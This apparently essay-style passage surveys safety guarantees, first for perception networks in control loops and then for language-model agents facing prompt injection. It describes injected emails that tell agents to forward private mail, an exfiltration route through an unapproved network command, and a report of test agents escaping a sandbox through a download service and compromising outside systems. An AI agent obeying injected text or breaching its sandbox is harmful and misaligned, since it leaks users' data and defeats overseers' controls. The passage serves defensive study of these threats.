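If a 5% total chance of a bound failing is split equally among five regions, each bound must hold with 99% confidence. A search program chooses the region boundaries and can also divide the 5% unequally. It prioritizes regions that the system visits often and errors early in a run, because early errors have more time to grow.

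A closed-loop proof then uses these bounds, working forwards in time like Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS. At each step, the network's error can take any value within the bound for the system's current region. The bounds hold for the whole run with at least 95% confidence, so if no unsafe state is reachable, the system is safe with at least that confidence.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems and compared it with bounds that vary with time instead of state. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a network estimates the car's position from blurred pictures. With seven regions, the range of reachable positions, summed over 90 steps, was 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the range was much larger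 than with the time-based bounds.

The gain was slight for a model racing car that used a laser scanner to go round a corner. With nine regions, the proof showed that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.99 centimetres for the best time-based bounds. Both results are informative because they concern the car's distance from a wall rather than the network's accuracy. But a confidence of 95% allows one run in 20 to break the error bounds. To reach 99.9999% with this method, engineers would need at least 999,999 recorded runs, and more if they divided the allowed failure rate among regions.

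Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction while the system is running, in the shield described earlier. Because the shield changes which pictures the camera takes, they suggest collecting new data with the shield switched on, recalculating the sets of possible states and repeating, but they have not tested whether this process converges. Geng and colleagues do not have this problem because they use their bounds only in the proof, so the vehicle drives exactly as it did when they collected the data.

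### A change of weather

Geng and colleagues trained the Mountain Car network on sharp pictures and added blur only when recording the runs. The error bounds were still valid for blurred pictures because the recorded runs included the blur. This kind of guarantee therefore depends more on the conditions in which engineers measure the errors than on those in which the network was trained.

The guarantee is also an average over those conditions. Suppose 95 of the 99 recorded drives were sunny and four were foggy, and the foggy ones had the four largest errors. The 95th number on the list is the largest error from a sunny drive. Over a year with the same mixture of weather, about 95% of drives stay within the bound, but on a foggy day perhaps none do. Engineers who want a guarantee for fog have to record enough foggy drives to calculate a separate bound, as Watson and colleagues made a separate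 table for darkness.

Peper and colleagues replace single error rates with ranges and estimate how likely a new environment's error rates are to fall within them. Their guarantee is the lowest chance of success for any rates within the ranges.

They tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, with noisy estimates of where the target is. In the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the estimated probability that the old ranges still applied was between 65% and 78%. They then shifted the noise to one side by different amounts in ten new environments. The agent's success rate fell to 50.5% with the smallest shift and 2.5% with the largest, and the estimated probability was zero in all ten.

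The check therefore recognised environments in which the agent failed about half the time or more. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be sure whether those environments lay outside the old ranges. They also calculated the probability for each state separately and reported the median, so a new environment could score well even if the network had become much worse in a few states, such as those next to the barrier.

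### A change of airport

Suppose that engineers have measured a taxiing network's errors at one airport, and the airline wants to use it at another where the centreline is worn. The controller and the aircraft are the same, so any proof that concerns only them still holds. The measurements of the network do not carry over, and the amount of work needed to replace them depends on the method:

| Method | What engineers assume about future conditions | New measurements | New calculations |
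|---|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | They lie within the range tested | The share of outputs inside M | None if the network still conforms |
| Correction while driving | The inferred set always contains the true state | Pairs of true states and outputs | Retraining the network that infers possible states |
| Error rates for each condition | They are on the list, in any order | A table of error rates for the new airport | The failure probability (about 80 seconds for TaxiNet's bright and dark stretches) |
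| State-dependent error bounds | New runs resemble the recorded ones, with the same controller | Complete runs at the new airport | The error bounds and all reachable states (212 hours for the racing car with nine regions) |
| Conformal shield | New pictures resemble those used to set the 95% | Pictures with known true states | The sets of possible states |

A contract is the easiest of these to reuse. It describes what the aircraft can tolerate, so engineers at the new airport only have to test whether the network's outputs still satisfy it. If they do not, the engineers can look for a different contract that the new outputs satisfy and that still keeps the aircraft safe.

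Most of these methods give no warning when conditions change. A light sensor can detect darkness, so the aircraft can hand control back to the pilot. Worn paint is harder to detect because it affects the same camera and network that would be used to detect it. A monitor like the one Cheng and colleagues built would raise an alarm if the faded line pushed a neuron outside its recorded range, but it would miss any error in the estimated position of the aircraft that occurred while every neuron stayed within its range.

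## Does the argument hold for language-model agents?

Engineers can measure a taxiing network's errors in the light and weather they expect, but the makers of a language-model agent can rarely list the conditions it will work in. In such an agent, a general language model reads text and decides which tools to use, for example to search an inbox, open a file or send a message. The result of each tool call goes back to the model as text, so the agent runs in a closed loop, like the braking car.

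In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent will read, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

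*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and elsewhere, applies the system-first argument to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component and places the requirements on the software that carries out the model's requests.

### Instructions and addresses

The natural requirement is that the model follow only the user's instructions. Making this precise requires defining which words in the model's input are instructions and who gave them. This is hard because the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and outside content is sometimes supposed to direct the agent. Suppose Alice tells her email assistant to do whatever Maria asks in her latest message. If Maria asks for a floor plan, Alice wants the assistant to send it, but the same request from a stranger could be an attack.

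A stricter rule requiring the model to ignore every instruction in an email would forbid Alice's task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar case, in which an agent must learn from a web page how to use another program. The paper lists a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data as an open research question.

The requirement on the system is easier to write. In the style of the braking formula, it is:

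G [ the agent sends file d to address a, and d is private ⇒ a is approved ]

When the model outputs a request to send a file, ordinary software can look up the file's label and check the address against a list. If the file is private and the address is not on the list, the software refuses the request. The requirement therefore holds whatever caused the request, even if the model picked the wrong address by mistake.

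"Private" and "approved" have the same role as "object" in the braking requirement. Someone has to supply the labels and the list, and may get them wrong, but another person can read and correct them. Like the braking formula, this one is incomplete, because an assistant that never sends anything satisfies it.

### One hostile email

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise her unread mail and reply to anyone who wants a meeting. One of the messages is hostile, and the model obeys it. The sending rule stops some of the possible consequences:

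| What the hostile email asks for | Does the sending rule stop it? | What the model should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Forward a private file to the attacker | Yes | Treated the request as part of the email's text |
| Forward the file to an approved colleague who should not see it | No | Noticed that Alice had not asked for this |
| Copy a sentence from the file into a meeting reply | Only if the "private" label follows the sentence | Kept the file's contents out of the reply |
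| Delete the other messages | No, this needs a separate rule | Left them alone |
| State in the summary that a supplier has a new bank account | No, because the agent sends nothing | Reported this as the sender's claim |

Security engineers' method for the copied sentence is information-flow control, which labels data and tracks the labels as the data move. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, software has to assume that the model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. Once the assistant has opened one private file, everything it writes counts as private, even a harmless "Tuesday at three suits me".

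Keeping a secret out of the model's input does not always protect it either. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tested a trusted boundary between agents and data. In four trials, the agent reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered its input and included it in its final answer. In another, the agent inferred protected information from the number of rows that a filtered search returned.

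The rule also works only if the software checks every route by which data can leave. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, once required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown domains, but it allowed a common network-testing command without approval. An attacker could inject an instruction that made the agent send data out with that command. In a more serious failure during internal tests at OpenAI, the sandbox restricted direct connections, but agents reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software. They then compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

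*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes both failures to incomplete enforcement and does not count them as evidence against system-level rules as such. That is fair, but complete enforcement is still difficult in practice. A proof about the sending rule assumes a complete list of the ways to send, just as a proof about a car assumes an adequate model of the road. A capable agent may find a way to send that is missing from the list.

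### Which disclosures count as a leak?

A fixed list of addresses does not suit Alice, because she wants the assistant to tell strangers when she is free. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) looks for a requirement that allows this but rules out theft.

The classical requirement is noninterference, which means that nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data, whatever the attacker sends. This is a hyperproperty because it compares pairs of runs in which the attacker sends the same email but the private data differs. Noninterference is too strict here, since every honest reply about a meeting depends on the user's calendar.

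An assistant can also obey an injected instruction without causing a leak. If a stranger's email tells the assistant to send the calendar and it does, the stranger learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same safeguards but a model that never obeys untrusted text. It resembles the always-right network in the braking study. For any two possible values s and s′ of the private data, the requirement is:

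the attacker can tell s from s′ through the real agent ⇒ the attacker can tell s from s′ through the reference agent

The calendar reply meets this requirement. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it add the code to the reply, the reply violates the requirement, because no email could make the reference agent reveal the code.

Dongol proves that, for any plan, it is enough for the software to withdraw every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never give these tools back. The proof, which the proof checker Isabelle verified, assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the times when the model obeys an injection are fixed in advance. It covers attackers who see the content and order of messages, but not those who learn from the messages' exact timing.

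If the plan withdraws the sending tool in a separate step, that step has to come before the assistant reads its first email. An assistant that loses the tool only after reading the email and then a secret could send the secret first. If it loses the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, it could still send whatever it remembers from earlier sessions.

An assistant without a sending tool cannot answer the email it has just read. Dongol's requirement does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Even software that refused every call would meet the requirement. Alice could instead approve each message before it is sent. If she approves only the use of the tool, an injection can use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact text prevents this, because nothing else can be sent.

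### Guarantees without a robust model

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design that aims at a guarantee without trusting the model to resist injections. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads the emails and extracts information from them, but cannot call tools.
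3. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and these records, and allows or refuses it.

A hostile email cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the email. The email can still corrupt a value, for instance by making the second model extract the attacker's address instead of Maria's. The records and the policy are meant to catch this.

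A plan written in advance suits tasks whose steps do not depend on what the emails say. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents a more flexible system called ELBA. The model writes small Haskell programs, and a type checker rejects any program that could take a kind of action the developer has not allowed. The model may read data and then write another program. In the version that tracks information, reading untrusted data reduces the agent's permissions to those of the data's source.

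Zhou and colleagues compared the two systems on 21 tasks in a simulated workplace chat service, from a standard test called AgentDojo. Combining the tasks with five malicious goals gave 105 attacks. All four language models they tried resisted all 105, even with the policies switched off. To test the guarantee, Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case in ELBA, in which any sub-agent that read an injected instruction received it as its own task. They ran this test seven times, which made 735 attacks per model. The ranges below cover the four models:

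| System | Tasks completed without attacks (of 21) | Tasks completed under forced injections | Forced injections resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA, policies on | 8–10 | 40–48% | 100% |
| ELBA, policies off | 14–18 | 67–76% | 58–84% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 4–6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CaMeL, policies off | 13–17 | Not tested | Not tested |

The 100% figure does not depend on how well the models behave, because the software blocks the prohibited actions. But it covers only what the policies prohibit, and the policies also blocked much legitimate work. Under the ordinary attacks, the agents completed far fewer tasks with the policies on, and the policies prevented no additional attacks because the models had already resisted all of them.

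The comparison with CaMeL comes from the developers of a competing system and covers one group of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies CaMeL in teams of agents, describes its performance loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. The performance lost to a guarantee probably depends more on the tasks and the strictness of the policy than on the general design.

Other researchers focus on the language developers use to write the rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call against rules such as "the order belongs to this customer" or "make this change at most once, even after a retry". It defines these rules in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL for sequences of events, and Lean checks proofs about the same code that runs in the product. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a company's written policy into rules and checks them for faults before the agent starts. Under attack, agents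 using it completed 67.4% of their tasks, more than agents using Progent, a competing system.

These results may not carry over to agents with broader powers. When *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that run commands on a computer, neither clearly reduced the success of attacks, although the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations.

### Models trained to resist

Developers have meanwhile made the models themselves much harder to mislead. Anthropic reports results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which used 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most others. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through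 the screen, where the rate was 4.1%. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training a model against an automated attacker. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of that attacker's direct injections and kept its general abilities. ELBA's policies, by contrast, lowered task completion under attack by 23 to 33 percentage points.

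A rate of 0.1% can still be too high. If an attacker sends one email to 1,000 assistants and each has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice, copies of the same model are likely to react similarly to an attack, so the attacker may fail everywhere or succeed in many inboxes at once.

The rates also depend heavily on who is attacking. Human testers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of one set of scenarios, while OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% success rate after fifteen attempts against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September figure for the same model, on a larger set of attacks, is 4.8%. Conformal prediction would not turn such figures into a guarantee, because it requires new cases to resemble the recorded ones, and attackers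 look for cases that differ from them. OpenAI calls robustness to these attacks "a hard, open problem".

The two approaches work well together because a resistant model rarely requests a prohibited action, and a rule limits the damage when it does. Anthropic also surrounds its models with detectors, one for suspicious incoming text and another for dangerous actions. These detectors are parts of the system, but they are learned classifiers, so they lower the error rate without providing a proof. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a language model as the final judge of whether an action is allowed, because nobody has a precise specification for that judge either.

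### Open-ended tasks

A car has to keep a safe distance from other vehicles on every journey, so its engineers can write that requirement once. A language-model agent may get a different task every few minutes. A rule against sending email is sensible while the agent summarises a user's inbox, but it would prevent the agent from sending conference invitations if the user asked for that next.

Somebody therefore has to derive a policy from each ordinary-language request. "Do not share sensitive data" is a requirement on the system, but "sensitive" is about as hard to define as "pedestrian". Tasks like this violate the premise that engineers can state precisely what the whole system must do.

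*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating such sentences into formal rules automatically and checking that the sentence and the rules would always lead to the same decision. It concedes that the check could only be probabilistic, because the sentence is ambiguous. *Sapien* (2026), another policy language, lets developers include conditions in plain English, which a language model judges. This is practical, but it puts a learned component with no precise specification back into the part of the system that enforces the rules. Dongol's definition does not help either, because it excludes agents whose model chooses every step as it goes. Those agents have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

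*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) extends the system-first approach to AI systems in general. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which together produce a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. These three components correspond to the environment E, the property Φ and the verifier in Seshia and colleagues' scheme. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

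For the sending rule, a world model could consist of files, labels, addresses and tool calls. For a rule that the assistant must never help anyone defraud Alice's employer, the model would have to describe what people do after reading the assistant's messages. The Berkeley researchers doubted that anyone could list the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic, and an agent with web access has a much larger environment. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. This is a good answer for narrow specifications, but the guarantee for a broad one would be only as reliable as its model of human behaviour, and nobody has yet built such a model.

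### Harm through text alone

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about a model's safety have no answer until somebody specifies where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which an email persuades the reader to open a malicious link or attachment. The email can be an ordinary message about a deadline, because the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. The model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email. They would put the defence where the email arrives, in mail scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

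This is a system-first argument, but the system now includes mail software that the model's developer neither builds nor controls. Unlike a carmaker, which can add a radar if its network misses pedestrians, the developer can't add a mail scanner to every inbox.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about deliberate misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to prompt injection. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, is closer to their position than the two titles suggest. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful.

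A rule about tool calls can't catch harm that lies in what the agent tells its own user, such as the false bank account in Alice's summary or wrong medical advice. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that studying the model itself makes sense for flawed advice. Software could compare account numbers with a list of known suppliers, but no comparable list exists for most of what an assistant might say, so the accuracy requirement has to apply to the model.

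### One model in many unknown systems

The developer of a general language model cannot derive the model's requirements from any one system, because it sells the same model for use in email assistants, coding tools and products that do not exist yet. The developer doesn't know which files a particular user considers private or which addresses that user's employer has approved. A supplier of camera modules, by contrast, can ask a carmaker how far ahead the car must detect pedestrians.

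Developers of language models describe how the model should behave in general. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution for Claude and trains its models towards the values in it. Such a document is a component-level requirement because it applies to the model's behaviour in any product that contains it. But it is not a specification in the strict sense. Nobody can turn a value such as honesty into a checkable condition on every possible input and output, so developers test particular consequences of the document instead.

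The results can still be useful to someone building a system. In simulated conversations, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models but accepted unverifiable claims of authority somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A company that builds an email assistant on this model should therefore not rely on the model to judge whether a message "from Alice's manager" is genuine. Its software can verify the sender before the model reads the message.
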